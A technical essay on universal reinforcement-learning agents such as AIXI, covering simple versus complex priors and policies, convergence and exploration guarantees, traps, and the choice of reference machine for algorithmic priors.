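"Do nothing" and "always pull the left arm" are both very short policies. The dogmatic prior for either has complexity little more than K(U) + K(ε), and with ε = 0.01 the interpreter in the other direction takes only 7 bits. In the earlier bandit example, this ε is small enough to keep the agent on the left arm forever. A limit on K(ξ) loose enough to allow a useful universal prior would probably also allow these dogmatic priors.

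Short policies can also be harmful. One of the simplest is to wait in a corner for fear of traps. Simplicity protects against a designer building in detailed instructions, but gives little protection against a general bias towards inaction.

### Complex priors with simple optimal policies

The converse inequality, K(ξ) ≤ K(π*ξ) + c, is false. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* describes a very complex environment that produces observations with no pattern and gives the highest reward when the agent applies a simple function to each one, such as copying it. The environment may take millions of bits to describe, even though "copy the last observation" fully describes an optimal policy.

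The prior can be complex even when every environment in it is simple, because the weights can carry information. In the earlier example with three locked doors, choosing the middle door was optimal for any weight w(ν₁) between 0.2 and 0.8. Let w(ν₁) be 0.5 followed by a million random digits. Anyone who has a program for ξ can recover these digits, since w(ν₁) is the probability of a reward behind the left door. K(ξ) is therefore at least about 3.3 million bits, but the optimal policy is still to choose the middle door.

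We can't infer from an agent's simple behaviour that its prior is simple, because much of the prior may not affect what the agent does in the situations it has faced.

A simple optimal policy also doesn't show that an environment is a good place to be. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* defines the difficulty of an environment as the complexity of its simplest best policy. By this measure hell is among the easiest environments, because every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter describe traps as parts of an environment that have a simple optimal policy but may give very low rewards. An agent that only sought situations with simple optimal policies might therefore enter a trap.

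### Is a simple policy good in itself?

One justification for preferring simple hypotheses does not obviously extend to policies. Demski explains the difference in terms of scarcity. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so giving more weight to one hypothesis means giving less to others. At most 1,024 hypotheses can each have a weight of 1/1024 or more, so an agent has to choose which hypotheses to favour.

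Expected reward is not scarce in this way. If an agent discovers that one policy is better than it thought, this doesn't make any other policy worse. And if a short rule and an enormous table prescribe the same actions, they have the same value in every environment, so maximising V(π, ξ) doesn't favour the short rule.

Still, many people feel that keeping one's rules simple is wise, and Demski finds the idea plausible. The discussion that followed produced several explanations, and in most of them the benefit comes from something other than the policy's simplicity.

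Kosoy explains simple policies as a by-product of simple hypotheses. If an agent draws a simple hypothesis ν in posterior sampling, the policy it follows is also simple, because K(π*ν) ≤ K(ν) + c. The agent doesn't need a separate preference for simple policies.

How simple such a policy is depends on which hypothesis is drawn. With the weights 2^(−K), the average complexity of a hypothesis drawn from the prior is infinite. Describing the number i takes at most about log₂ i + 2 log₂ log₂ i bits, so the i-th environment in the list adds at least a constant divided by i log i to the average, and these terms have an infinite sum. A draw may still often be simple, because the infinite average comes from the prior's very heavy tail. As evidence accumulates, the draws also depend more on the true environment, which may be complex.

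An AIXI agent plans with the whole mixture ξ rather than any one hypothesis, so its policy is simple because ξ is. The policy can have a short description even when the true environment is complex.

Kosoy also suggests a way to apply the razor more directly to policies. Some learning algorithms maintain both a policy and an estimate of the reward that will follow from each state. This pair can be treated as an incomplete hypothesis that the policy achieves at least the estimated reward, with the rest of the environment left unspecified. A prior over incomplete hypotheses could then give more weight to simple pairs, so that the preference for simplicity applies to a claim that can be true or false, as it does in prediction.

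An agent that cannot compute the value of a policy may have to estimate it from trials. If it compares many policies and takes the one with the best results, it may pick one that was merely lucky. Favouring simple policies reduces this risk.

Suppose the agent tests each policy in n independent trials, each with a total reward between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, with probability at least 95% every policy's average result is within

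√[(K(π) ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n]

of its true value. To derive this, we allow each policy a chance of error of 0.05 × 2^(−K(π)), and these chances add up to at most 0.05. After 1000 trials, the margin is 0.07 for a policy of 10 bits, 0.19 for one of 100 bits and 0.59 for one of 1000 bits. A simple policy with good results is more trustworthy than a complex one with equally good results.

The derivation uses only the fact that the numbers 2^(−K(π)) sum to at most 1. Any other weights with this property would work, provided that the agent fixed them before seeing the results. If it gave a weight of ½ to a policy a million bits long, the margin for that policy would be tight. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a critical note on results of this type in machine learning, objects that they seem to depend on a special definition of simplicity when they do not. It asks why choosing the simplest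 theory compatible with the evidence should lead to the truth better than choosing the one whose statement contains the fewest letters "e".

The noise argument supports deciding in advance which policies to trust on little evidence. Program length is one way to do so, and has the advantage that it is hard to adjust afterwards to suit a favourite policy. The argument does not apply to an ideal agent that can compute V(π, ξ) exactly, because its calculations have no noise.

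One participant proposed planning as inference, where the agent treats its own actions as uncertain events, like everything else in its model of the world. The agent assumes that things will go well and infers which actions are most probable given that assumption. If its model gives simple policies a higher prior probability, a preference for simple policies is another case of preferring simple hypotheses.

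But a preference for simple policies can now reduce reward. Let a policy's prior probability be proportional to 2^(−K(π)), and let its value be the probability that things go well. A policy of 10 bits with value 0.5 is then 512 times as probable, given success, as a policy of 20 bits with value 1. An agent that picked the more probable policy would give up half of the available value for a policy that is ten bits shorter. Critics in the discussion said this bias was an unexplained assumption with no clear purpose. The reply was that methods of this kind seem to work well in practice, and that they let an agent plan with all the tools it uses to model the world, such as analogy and imitation.

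**Simplicity only for predictions.** Another participant corrected Demski's initial assumption that engineers push neural networks that choose actions towards simplicity as much as those that make predictions. Several leading algorithms of the time gave the action-choosing network a bonus for varied actions, which does not make the policy simpler. Where engineers did penalise large network weights, a common way to keep a network simple, the networks were mostly predicting something, such as future reward or the result of a search. On this view, an agent needs a simple rule for predicting an action's reward but not for choosing the action.

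This matches the theory well. AIXI uses simplicity to weight its hypotheses, and it chooses actions by plain maximisation. Engineering practice is weak evidence about ideal agents, though, because engineers adopt whatever makes training succeed.

Other agents can more easily predict, trust and check a simple policy. People take a commitment more seriously if they can understand it and see clearly when someone has broken it. Complicated rules have more borderline cases that opponents can exploit. One participant compared a rule to a line drawn on the ground. An elaborate shape has a longer boundary than a circle, so it has more doubtful spots.

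If other agents respond to what the agent does, their responses are part of the environment, and the policy's value already reflects them. Maximising V(π, ξ) will then produce a predictable policy where predictability raises that value. But others may also want to read the policy itself before they deal with the agent. In Hutter's model the environment has no access to the agent's internal workings, so V(π, ν) does not include the benefit of having a policy that others can read.

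An agent with limited resources can search only so many policies, so it is natural to start with the short ones. If a problem has no simple solution, the agent would probably not have found a solution anyway, so it loses little by assuming that a simple one exists. This is a reason to look at simple policies first, but not to prefer a simple policy to a better complex one that the agent has already found.

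### Paying for simplicity

A designer can also add simplicity to the agent's goal. *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) describes planners that maximise

total reward − β × K(actions)

where K(actions) is the complexity of the sequence of actions that the policy produces from a given starting state, and β sets the price of a bit. Suppose one plan earns a total reward of 10 with a sequence of 300 bits, and another earns 9.9 with a sequence of 20 bits. The planner prefers the simpler plan if β is above 0.1/280, or about 0.00036.

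If β is low enough, the planner gives up no reward and uses simplicity only to break ties, choosing the simplest of the optimal plans. Demski's objection does not apply here, because all the candidates have the same value. This tie-breaker would also stop a designer from hiding instructions in the choice between equally good policies.

A simple policy can still produce complex actions. In the environment that rewards copying random observations, the best policy can be described in a few words, but its actions are as random as the observations. If we penalized complex actions, we would count this policy as very complex. To limit what a designer can hide in an agent, we should instead keep K(ξ) and the length of the tie-breaking rule small, because everything else in the agent's behaviour then has to come from its percepts.

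## Under what conditions does the agent come to act near-optimally as it learns?

Any prior that gives the true environment ν positive weight lets the agent learn the value of its own policy from its percepts, but this does not ensure that the agent comes to follow a good policy. That requires either a sufficiently optimistic prior or something else that makes the agent explore.

### What dominance secures

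In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when two probability distributions come to agree as data accumulate. Sunehag and Hutter apply it to agents. For a policy π and a history h, let D(h) be the largest difference between the probabilities that ξ and ν give to any future event after h when the agent follows π. If every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under ν, then the two distributions merge, meaning that D(h) goes to zero with probability 1 as π acts in ν. Dominance guarantees this condition on zero-probability events.

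The events may concern the whole infinite future, such as "the reward never falls below 0.5 again", so merging is stronger than learning to predict the next percept. Because values lie between 0 and 1,

|V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, ν | h)| ≤ D(h)

which is why, as described earlier, the agent comes to estimate the value of its own policy correctly.

The agent doesn't have to identify ν for D(h) to vanish. If the weight of ν has risen to 0.99, then D(h) is at most 0.01, because the other environments make up only 1% of the mixture. But D(h) can also vanish while ν has a tiny weight, if the rest of the weight lies on environments that agree with ν about everything that can happen under π. An agent with a dogmatic prior can therefore be right about the results of obeying while it remains 99% sure of a hell that does not exist.

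Merging also happens without averaging over environments. Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that evaluates its policy only in the environment ρ that minimises K(ρ) − log₂ ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability that ρ gives the percepts so far. The result is weaker for a prior that also penalises slow programs, because the error then goes to zero only on average over time, and only for environments whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

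For a policy π that is optimal in ξ, V(π, ξ | h) equals V*(ξ | h), so we can split its regret after h into two parts:

V*(ν | h) − V(π, ν | h) = [V*(ν | h) − V*(ξ | h)] + [V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, ν | h)]

Merging makes the second bracket go to zero, so the regret vanishes exactly when the first bracket does, that is, when the agent's estimate of the best achievable value approaches the true value. This is an elementary identity, not a published theorem. The agent can't keep overestimating the best achievable value, because it acts on its estimate and sees the results, but it can underestimate that value forever.

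### Why AIXI stops exploring

Lasting pessimism doesn't require a specially constructed prior. Orseau's *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) proved that AIXI can remain suboptimal and extended the result to any fixed prior. Leike proves the version of this result in Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

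The proof starts with an environment μ that has two actions. Staying gives reward ½. Leaving at step t sends the agent on a detour that gives no reward and ends back where it started. The detour is long enough that the rewards after it add at most 1/t to the agent's value. With γ = 0.99, a detour that begins at step 1000 lasts 688 steps.

1. Suppose AIXI left infinitely often in μ. Each time, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero.
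2. By merging, AIXI's own estimate V*(ξ | h) would also go to zero at those times.
3. But μ is deterministic, so while μ is the true environment its weight never falls below the prior weight w(μ). Staying forever is worth ½ in μ and therefore at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture, so V*(ξ | h) can't fall below w(μ)/2.
4. This is a contradiction, so there is some step t₀ after which AIXI always stays.

Now let the true environment ν be identical to μ until step t₀, after which leaving gives reward 1 forever. AIXI receives the same percepts in ν as it would in μ, so it stays. From t₀ on, its value is ½, although 1 is possible.

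According to Leike, Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent settles for a strategy once it expects to lose more than it gains by exploring further. The prior contains ν and many similar environments in which leaving yields more reward from some step on. But the agent loses nearly all of its value if a detour fails, so leaving for an immediate reward of 1 is worthwhile only if the agent considers success at least about as likely as failure.

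Other deterministic agents have a similar problem. Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that, for any computable discounting, no deterministic policy's regret goes to zero in every computable environment. An agent that keeps making long explorations keeps losing value in environments where there is nothing to find. If it stops, it can miss a change in the environment.

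A weaker goal is for the average regret over time to go to zero. No computable deterministic policy achieves even this, because an environment can run the policy's program and reward only the actions the policy does not take.

### Dominance plus optimism

Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI succeeds if its prior is optimistic as well as dominant.

**The convergence theorem.** Suppose that ξ dominates ν and that the agent follows a policy π that is optimal in ξ. Suppose also that, with probability 1, there is a time after which V*(ξ | h) ≥ V*(ν | h) for every history h that the agent reaches. Then, with probability 1, for every ε > 0 there is a time after which π is always ε-optimal in ν.

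The proof is short. Once the history is long enough,

V(π, ν | h) ≥ V(π, ξ | h) − ε

= V*(ξ | h) − ε

≥ V*(ν | h) − ε

The first line follows from merging, the second from the choice of π, and the third from optimism. If ξ instead falls short of V*(ν | h) by at most η, then by the same argument the regret eventually stays below η + ε.

The prior can be optimistic for the wrong reasons, as long as the overall reward expected under it is high enough at the histories that actually occur. It doesn't have to identify the best policy, and it can assign probability to rewards that don't exist.

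Sunehag and Hutter call the assumption restrictive, and it's harder to satisfy in a good environment than in a poor one. If V*(ν | h) is 0.99, the agent has to expect a value of at least 0.99. By Markov's inequality, it can then put at most 2% of its weight on environments in which its policy gets less than 0.5. If V*(ν | h) is 0.1, the agent only has to expect a value of at least 0.1.

### A walk along a line

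Their example is a line of six squares, s₁ to s₆. The agent starts at s₁ and moves one square left or right at each step, and a move past either end leaves it where it is. The reward is 0 at s₁ and −1 at each of s₂ to s₅. At s₆ the reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. Rewards and values are unscaled in this example, so the value is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and we can take γ = 0.9.

If the end pays +1, walking right means four steps at −1 and then +1 forever:

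−(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.6561/0.1 ≈ 3.12

If the end pays −1, the agent does best to turn back as soon as it finds out. It then has nine steps at −1 before it reaches s₁ again:

−(1 − 0.9⁹)/0.1 ≈ −6.13

Staying at s₁ is worth 0. With equal weights, the walk is worth (3.12 − 6.13)/2 ≈ −1.50, so the agent stays put. It learns nothing at s₁, its weights never change, and if the end does pay +1 it forgoes 3.12 for good. The walk is worthwhile only if the first environment has more than about 66% of the weight, or, at equal weights, if the discount factor is 0.93 or higher. A preference for simplicity does not help, because the two environments differ only in the sign of one reward. (Sunehag and Hutter's text appears to swap the labels of the two environments when it says in which one the walk is optimal.)

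Now add a third environment in which s₆ pays a large prize B at every step. Let it have weight 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. The value of the walk becomes

0.495 × (3.12 − 6.13) + 0.01 × (6.561B − 3.439)

which is positive for any B above about 23.2. With a prize of 24, the agent walks to the end and sees which environment it is in. From then on, V*(ξ | h) equals V*(ν | h), the theorem's condition holds, and the agent acts optimally. It does so even though the prize was a false hope. If the end pays −1, the agent has paid 6.13 to find out, and the theorem doesn't count this loss because it occurs before the agent has learned.

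Sunehag and Hutter note that a high enough prize guarantees optimality for any γ. This requires that rewards have no fixed upper limit. If we rescale the reward range of −1 to 24 to lie between 0 and 1, the agent that stays at s₁ when the reward at the end is +1 has a regret of only about 0.012. The prize makes the agent explore, but on this scale it had little to gain from exploring.

### Planning with several priors

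A designer may not know which prior will be optimistic enough. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, described earlier, works under a weaker condition because it plans with a finite set of mixtures that all dominate ν. If, from some time on, at least one mixture is optimistic at every point in the agent's history, even if it isn't always the same one, the agent's regret goes to zero, as in the theorem for a single prior.

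The agent may switch mixtures at every step and so never complete a plan. To handle this in the proof, Sunehag and Hutter construct an imaginary environment in which the percept probabilities at each step are those of the mixture the agent is using at that step. They show by induction that the agent's value in this environment is at least as high as the highest value achievable under any single mixture. Since all the mixtures have nearly merged with ν along the agent's path, the imaginary environment is also close to ν there, and the agent achieves nearly that highest value in ν.

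In the earlier bandit example, suppose the agent plans with both the dogmatic prior and an ordinary prior. The left arm has a value of 0.3 under the dogmatic prior, and the untried right arm has a value of 0.5 under the ordinary one. So the agent pulls the right arm and receives 0.9, which rules out the hell after one step.

An agent of this kind no longer maximises expected reward under a single set of beliefs, which the standard axioms of rational choice require. Under these axioms, an agent accepts one side of a bet exactly when it is willing to reject the other. Sunehag and Hutter defend the agent by relaxing this condition, so that an agent that rejects one side must accept the other but may also be willing to accept either. Taking both sides can be a sure loss if they are offered together, but an agent that acts step by step takes one bet at a time. If it sees the outcomes only of the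 bets it accepts, it has to accept some in order to learn.

### Agents that keep exploring

Other agents use an ordinary prior but add exploration that the prior doesn't recommend. Researchers use three standards for them, which differ in the kind of convergence:

- *Strong asymptotic optimality* means that the regret goes to zero with probability 1.
- *Asymptotic optimality in mean* means that the expected regret goes to zero.
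- *Weak asymptotic optimality* means that the average of the regret over the first t steps goes to zero with probability 1.

The last two allow infinitely many serious mistakes, as long as these become improbable or rare.

Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy for deterministic environments. Given a list of environments, it usually acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions, which is about 14 actions at step one million. The bursts grow long enough to try any plan over the agent's whole horizon, but the fraction of time they take up approaches zero.

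BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores more deliberately. It computes how much it could expect to learn about the environment over its horizon if it aimed only to learn. If this amount exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for a whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the ξ-optimal policy. Leike explains that such an agent has to explore for whole horizons because a reward may lie at the end of a long unrewarding path, and the agent can't learn from a shorter trial whether that path is open.

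Thompson sampling is another name for posterior sampling. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a version without episodes, in which the agent draws a new environment after each horizon. In his thesis, Leike sorts the environments it might draw into three groups:

- In some, the optimal policy is also nearly optimal in ν, so drawing one does no harm.
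- Some promise more than ν can give. The agent follows their policies, gets less reward than they predicted, and lowers their weight.
- Some promise less than ν can give. Following their policies may reveal nothing, but whenever the agent draws from the first group, it gets more reward than these environments predicted, and they lose weight too.

The third group includes the hells that trap AIXI. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, the agent has about a 1% chance on each draw of getting something other than the hell. If environments where the right arm is better hold half of the remaining weight, the agent first pulls that arm after about 200 draws on average. With ε at one in a billion, it takes about two billion draws. The theorem guarantees convergence in both cases but gives no rate.

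Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. In their counterexample, the agent has to keep checking whether a two-step path has opened. If it never opens, then with γ = 0.9 the agent's regret returns to at least 0.045 at every check. They left open whether any randomising policy could be strongly optimal in general environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent In General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that one can, using an agent called Inq.

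| Agent | Environments | Condition on the horizon | Kind of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts, Lattimore and Hutter | Deterministic and computable | Fixed, from geometric discounting | Weak |
| BayesExp | Any countable class | Never shrinks, and grows more slowly than time | Weak |
| Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues | Any countable class | None | In mean |
| Inq, Cohen and colleagues | Computable, including random ones | Bounded | Strong |

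This exploration can lose more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which the first arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one unknown arm gives 1, and the others give 0. If there are 1000 unknown arms and the first arm gives 0.999, the Bayes-optimal policy pulls the first arm every time and loses a total reward of 1 over 1000 steps, compared with always pulling the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

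Sunehag and Hutter object to exploring only to gain information. If one option is known to give a reward between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first is more uncertain, but an optimistic agent would never try it because its best case is worse than the other's worst case.

### When mistakes are recoverable

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from the current history onward. Leike and colleagues also require the environment to be recoverable in order to bound the total reward the agent loses from the beginning. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the optimal one. In a recoverable environment, the difference between its expected value from then on and what it would have been after t optimal steps goes to zero as t grows.

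In a recoverable environment, any policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, provably has sublinear regret, meaning that the total undiscounted reward it loses over m steps, divided by m, goes to zero. The result also requires that the discount weights are positive and decreasing and that the horizon grows more slowly than time.

Recoverability depends on the horizon as well as the environment. With geometric discounting the horizon is fixed, so the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. When the horizon keeps growing, an environment with finitely many states is recoverable if the agent can always get back to the good ones. For example, the discount weights e^(−√t)/√t give a horizon that grows roughly as √t.

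Sublinear regret doesn't imply strong asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues consider a bandit with one arm that gives reward 1 and one that gives reward 0, and an agent that pulls the bad arm exactly at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The agent makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, but at each one its discounted value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value, so the gap doesn't converge to zero. This agent would be good enough for many purposes, which suggests that strong asymptotic optimality is a stricter standard than a designer needs.

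### Letting someone else explore first

The self-optimizing theorem also covers histories produced by another policy. Leike says the theorem has caused great confusion because its original statement didn't make this explicit. If some policy explores the class well enough, a Bayes-optimal agent that takes over from it has learned enough to act near-optimally, even if the agent would never have explored that much itself. In ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon, the agent comes to act near-optimally without another policy exploring first.

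This suggests a supervised learning phase, in which someone else controls the agent's actions before it acts freely. In the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant proposed that an operator could force the agent to try various actions so that it would learn that it wasn't in hell. The participant argued that all universal priors should lead to the same result after a long enough phase.

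For the dogmatic prior in the bandit, one forced pull of the right arm would be enough. But another participant asked how the operator would know when to stop. A prior might give large weight to an environment exactly like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training would correct this belief, because no operator would run the test.

The objection can be turned into a short proof that no training period whose length is fixed in advance works for every universal prior. If the training lasts T steps, we can change the hell χ so that it punishes departures from π only after step T. Until then, χ gives every percept the same probability as ξ does, even when the operator forces the agent to disobey π. The training therefore leaves the relative weights of χ and ξ unchanged, and afterwards the agent obeys π as before. The new prior takes only about K(T) more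 bits to describe than the old one. This proof is elementary and is not a published theorem.

Leike describes a related difficulty for an agent that explores first and then exploits. The agent should switch to exploiting once its policy is close to optimal in the true environment, but it can't check this without knowing the true environment.

The objector argued that forced exploration is unnecessary with a good prior, because the agent already explores sensibly, and may not be enough with a bad one. A learning phase would help with intermediate priors that reliably become good after a known amount of training, but nobody in the discussion knew of any. The proposer replied that an agent with limited computing power would at first only approximate its intended prior, so it would need a learning phase even if that prior were good.

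### An agent without a model of the environment

All the agents so far predict what the environment will do. Kim and Lee (2026) introduce AIQI, which instead predicts the return, meaning the discounted reward it will receive after each possible action. AIQI is the first agent without a model of the environment to be proved asymptotically optimal in general environments.

The agent uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, which are rules that give a probability for each possible return after a given history and action. At each step it usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it acts at random. The return over the next H steps isn't known until those steps are over, so Kim and Lee insert past returns into the history only every N steps and use N separate predictors. This way, the agent never needs a return it hasn't yet observed.

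With suitable settings, AIQI's regret is eventually at most ε with probability 1, for any ε > 0 chosen in advance. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for ε below ¼. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, under the theorem's settings, AIQI takes a random action at most once in 10,000 steps on average, computes returns over 917 steps, and uses intervals of at least 1,307 steps.

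The proof assumes that each mixture contains the true distribution of returns. This is a demanding assumption because the returns depend on what AIQI will do, which in turn depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee point out that a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, solves the problem.

The guarantee does not limit how long learning takes, and random actions can take very long to reveal a good plan. Suppose there are two possible actions at each step, and a plan requires 389 steps in a row that AIQI would not choose except at random. Each attempt then has a chance of about 10^(−1673) of completing the plan.

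In the opposite direction, Kim and Lee prove that if a policy's regret is eventually at most ε in every environment of a class, the policy is eventually ε-optimal in the mixture ξ. AIQI therefore eventually does about as well under the prior as a Bayes-optimal agent would from the same history, without computing ξ.

But AIQI is not self-optimizing. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments, given some histories generated by another policy, another agent would act optimally but AIQI would not act near-optimally. AIQI learns the value of each action assuming that the policy that generated the history continues.

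A supervised learning phase helps AIQI much less if the supervisor explores without also acting well. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.5 at every step, or enter a room where one button always gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. The supervisor demonstrates both options many times but, once inside the room, presses the good button only 10% of the time. AIQI learns that entering the room leads to a return of about 0.1, so it prefers to stay outside. AIXI can learn from the same demonstrations that the good button always gives 1, then enter the room and press it.

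### Guarantees that a trap can satisfy

Like the earlier guarantees about later errors, asymptotic optimality doesn't count what the agent loses by entering a trap. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent meets the standard even if it enters a hell it can't escape.

Requiring asymptotic optimality can force an agent to enter traps. Leike and colleagues observe that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all of them, since any trap might contain a hidden reward.

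The guarantee may do little to keep an agent such as AIQI safe. Suppose there are two actions, one of which gives reward 1 and the other of which ends all reward forever, and AIQI already prefers the safe one. If it acts at random once in 10,000 steps, it takes the fatal action with probability 0.00005 per step, and its chance of surviving 100,000 steps is about 0.7%. Yet its regret never exceeds the promised 0.1. With γ = 0.99, its regret is only about 0.005 while it survives, because it gives almost no weight to rewards thousands of steps ahead, and zero afterwards, when no action can earn reward.

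One reply is to restrict the class of environments. Sunehag and Hutter note that the guarantees are directly meaningful in safe environments, where the best possible value is the same after every history that can occur. Another reply is to use the cautious agent described earlier. The guarantee then applies to the actions the agent has not ruled out, which may not include the best one. Sunehag and Hutter want an agent to satisfy their axioms of rationality as well as the guarantees. Leike and colleagues would prefer guarantees for finite times but consider them unlikely without further assumptions.

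In the online discussion, one participant hoped for a minimum rate of exploration that would let an agent overcome a bad prior. Another replied that no such rate could be right for every prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the observations so far, and an experiment could distinguish between them but would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, and since the observations don't favor either theory, that probability has to come from the prior.

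## How should the reference machine be chosen?

Requiring the prior ξ to be simple favours one prior over another only after the designer has chosen a machine on which to measure simplicity. To describe the mixture that a universal machine U generates from random programs, we need little more than an interpreter for U. On U itself, the interpreter takes almost no code, because U runs its own programs directly. Every universal machine's prior, including the dogmatic one, therefore has a short description on that machine.

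In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how much can depend on this choice. Let U_nice be a natural-looking universal machine and s a string of a million coin flips. If U_nice is fed random bits, its probability of printing s is almost certainly only about 2^(−1,000,000). Now let U_bad print s if its first input bit is 0, and pass the remaining bits to U_nice if the first bit is 1. U_bad is universal, because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added to the front, but it prints s more than half the time. Most people would call U_bad rigged, but the definition of a universal machine doesn't distinguish it from U_nice.

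### Machines that look natural

*Universal Intelligence*, the 2007 paper that introduced the Legg-Hutter score, acknowledges that changing the reference machine can change how agents rank. It suggests limiting the machine's state-symbol complexity, which depends on how many internal states and tape symbols the machine has. According to the paper, switching from one simple machine to another should matter little for highly intelligent agents. State-symbol complexity can be measured without a second machine, but it depends on the format used to describe machines. A designer who started from a programming language instead of Turing machines would count different parts and could get a different ranking.

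Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had to choose a reference machine because they built a test that scores agents on randomly sampled environment programs. They note that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that can be described compactly using lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. A very complex machine could make bizarre environments the most likely ones. If the machine has to be complex, they would prefer one that closely resembles the real world, so that the test becomes a simulation of reality. They chose BF, a language with eight instructions, and added one for random symbols. BF programs are easy to sample, and they expected the choice to affect the scores without making the test useless.

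A machine modelled on the real world would give the true environment a large weight, which would tighten the Bayes-regret bound. But the designer would have to know a good deal about the world to build it, and the large weight would then come from that knowledge rather than from simplicity, as we had hoped.

### Short compilers

Leike and Hutter discuss a criterion from Hutter's 2005 book, which requires the machine behind the prior to have a short compiler, or interpreter, on the reference machine. They add that one could also require the reference machine to have a short compiler on the machine behind the prior. The aim is to exclude machines on which complicated and unusual environments have very short programs. U_bad fails the first requirement because its compiler on U_nice must contain the million bits of s. It passes the second because the compiler for U_nice on U_bad is one bit long.

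The two requirements together still allow a moderate dogma in favour of a short policy, as the bit counts for the dogmatic prior showed. Leike and Hutter raise the more basic objection that the criterion only moves the choice to the reference machine. Someone who starts from U_bad can apply the same test and will reject U_nice, because U_nice's compiler for U_bad is a million bits long.

### A random walk over machines

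Müller tried to do without a reference machine by letting all the universal machines judge one another. Natural machines, he reasoned, should be easy to simulate. He says that machine C emulates machine D through a string x if, for every input y,

C(xy) = D(y)

so that after reading x, C behaves exactly like D. This turns random input into a random walk. At each step the walk reads one more bit and moves to the machine that the current one has become. If both possible bits lead to universal machines, each has probability ½, and if only one does, the walk takes that one.

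The walk easily reaches U_nice from U_bad, but returning requires a million specific bits. Müller therefore hoped that the walk would have a stationary distribution, meaning that it would spend a fixed long-run share of its time at each machine, with a large share at natural ones. Averaging the machines' priors, weighted by these shares, would then give a prior that does not depend on any single machine.

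He proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all universal machines. The proof constructs a sequence M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, which he compares to a computer virus:

1. Mᵢ reads its next i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine U, which ensures that Mᵢ is universal too.
2. If any of the bits is 1, it turns into Mᵢ₊₁, a slightly modified copy of itself.
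3. The probability of moving on to the next copy is 1 − 2^(−i), so it is ½ at M₁, ¾ at M₂ and ⅞ at M₃.
4. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289. A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least this chance of following the sequence forever and never returning.

The long-run share of every machine is then zero, which leaves nothing to average with.

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, whenever a chosen string u appears in a machine's input, that machine starts behaving like a chosen universal machine. If u has two bits, the chosen universal machine's share of the distribution is at least ¼. But someone has to choose the string and the universal machine, and different choices give different shares.

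### Renaming

Müller's other proof suggests that no cleverer method would succeed either. Suppose we rename the outputs of every machine, so that whatever used to print the string "0" now prints s, and the reverse. If C emulated D through x before the renaming, the renamed C emulates the renamed D through the same x. All compiler lengths among the renamed machines are therefore what they were among the originals. No criterion that looks only at these lengths can tell U_nice from its renamed twin, on which s is as likely as "0" is on U_nice. The compilers between the twins are also equally long in both directions, because applying the swap twice restores the original. (This last point follows from Müller's result but is not a theorem in his paper.)

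Müller argues that every attempt to remove the machine from the definition will run into this ambiguity. To assign a complexity to a state of a gas, for instance, we first have to encode the state as a string. We can list positions before velocities or velocities before positions, and changing the encoding amounts to renaming the strings. We can't resolve the ambiguity by rejecting renamings that are far stranger than reordering a list, such as swapping "0" with a million random bits, because "stranger" here means "longer to describe", and description length again depends on the machine.

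An agent's actions have names too. A prior that stays the same when we swap the names of the two actions must give equal weight to the two heaven-and-hell environments, which seems fair. But if it must also stay the same when we swap the names at only some steps of a finite lifetime, the probabilities of the percepts can't depend on the actions, and every policy is optimal, as under the indifference prior. This elementary argument, which is not a published theorem, shows that a prior can be too neutral to plan with. A useful prior has to favour some namings, such as those in which a button keeps its function from one step to the next.

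### Symmetric rewards

Legg and Veness impose a milder symmetry. In their test, the first bit of each program determines whether the environment negates its rewards, so every environment has a mirror image of equal weight. Rewards run from −100 to +100, and an agent that acts at random scores 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mirror image replaces each reward r with 1 − r. The random agent acts the same way in both environments, so if the interaction never ends, its two values add up to 1 and its score is ½. Leike and Hutter call this a natural way to fix the scale.

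By the same calculation, any policy that ignores its rewards, such as "do nothing" or "always pull the left arm", also scores exactly ½. An agent has to respond to its rewards to do better.

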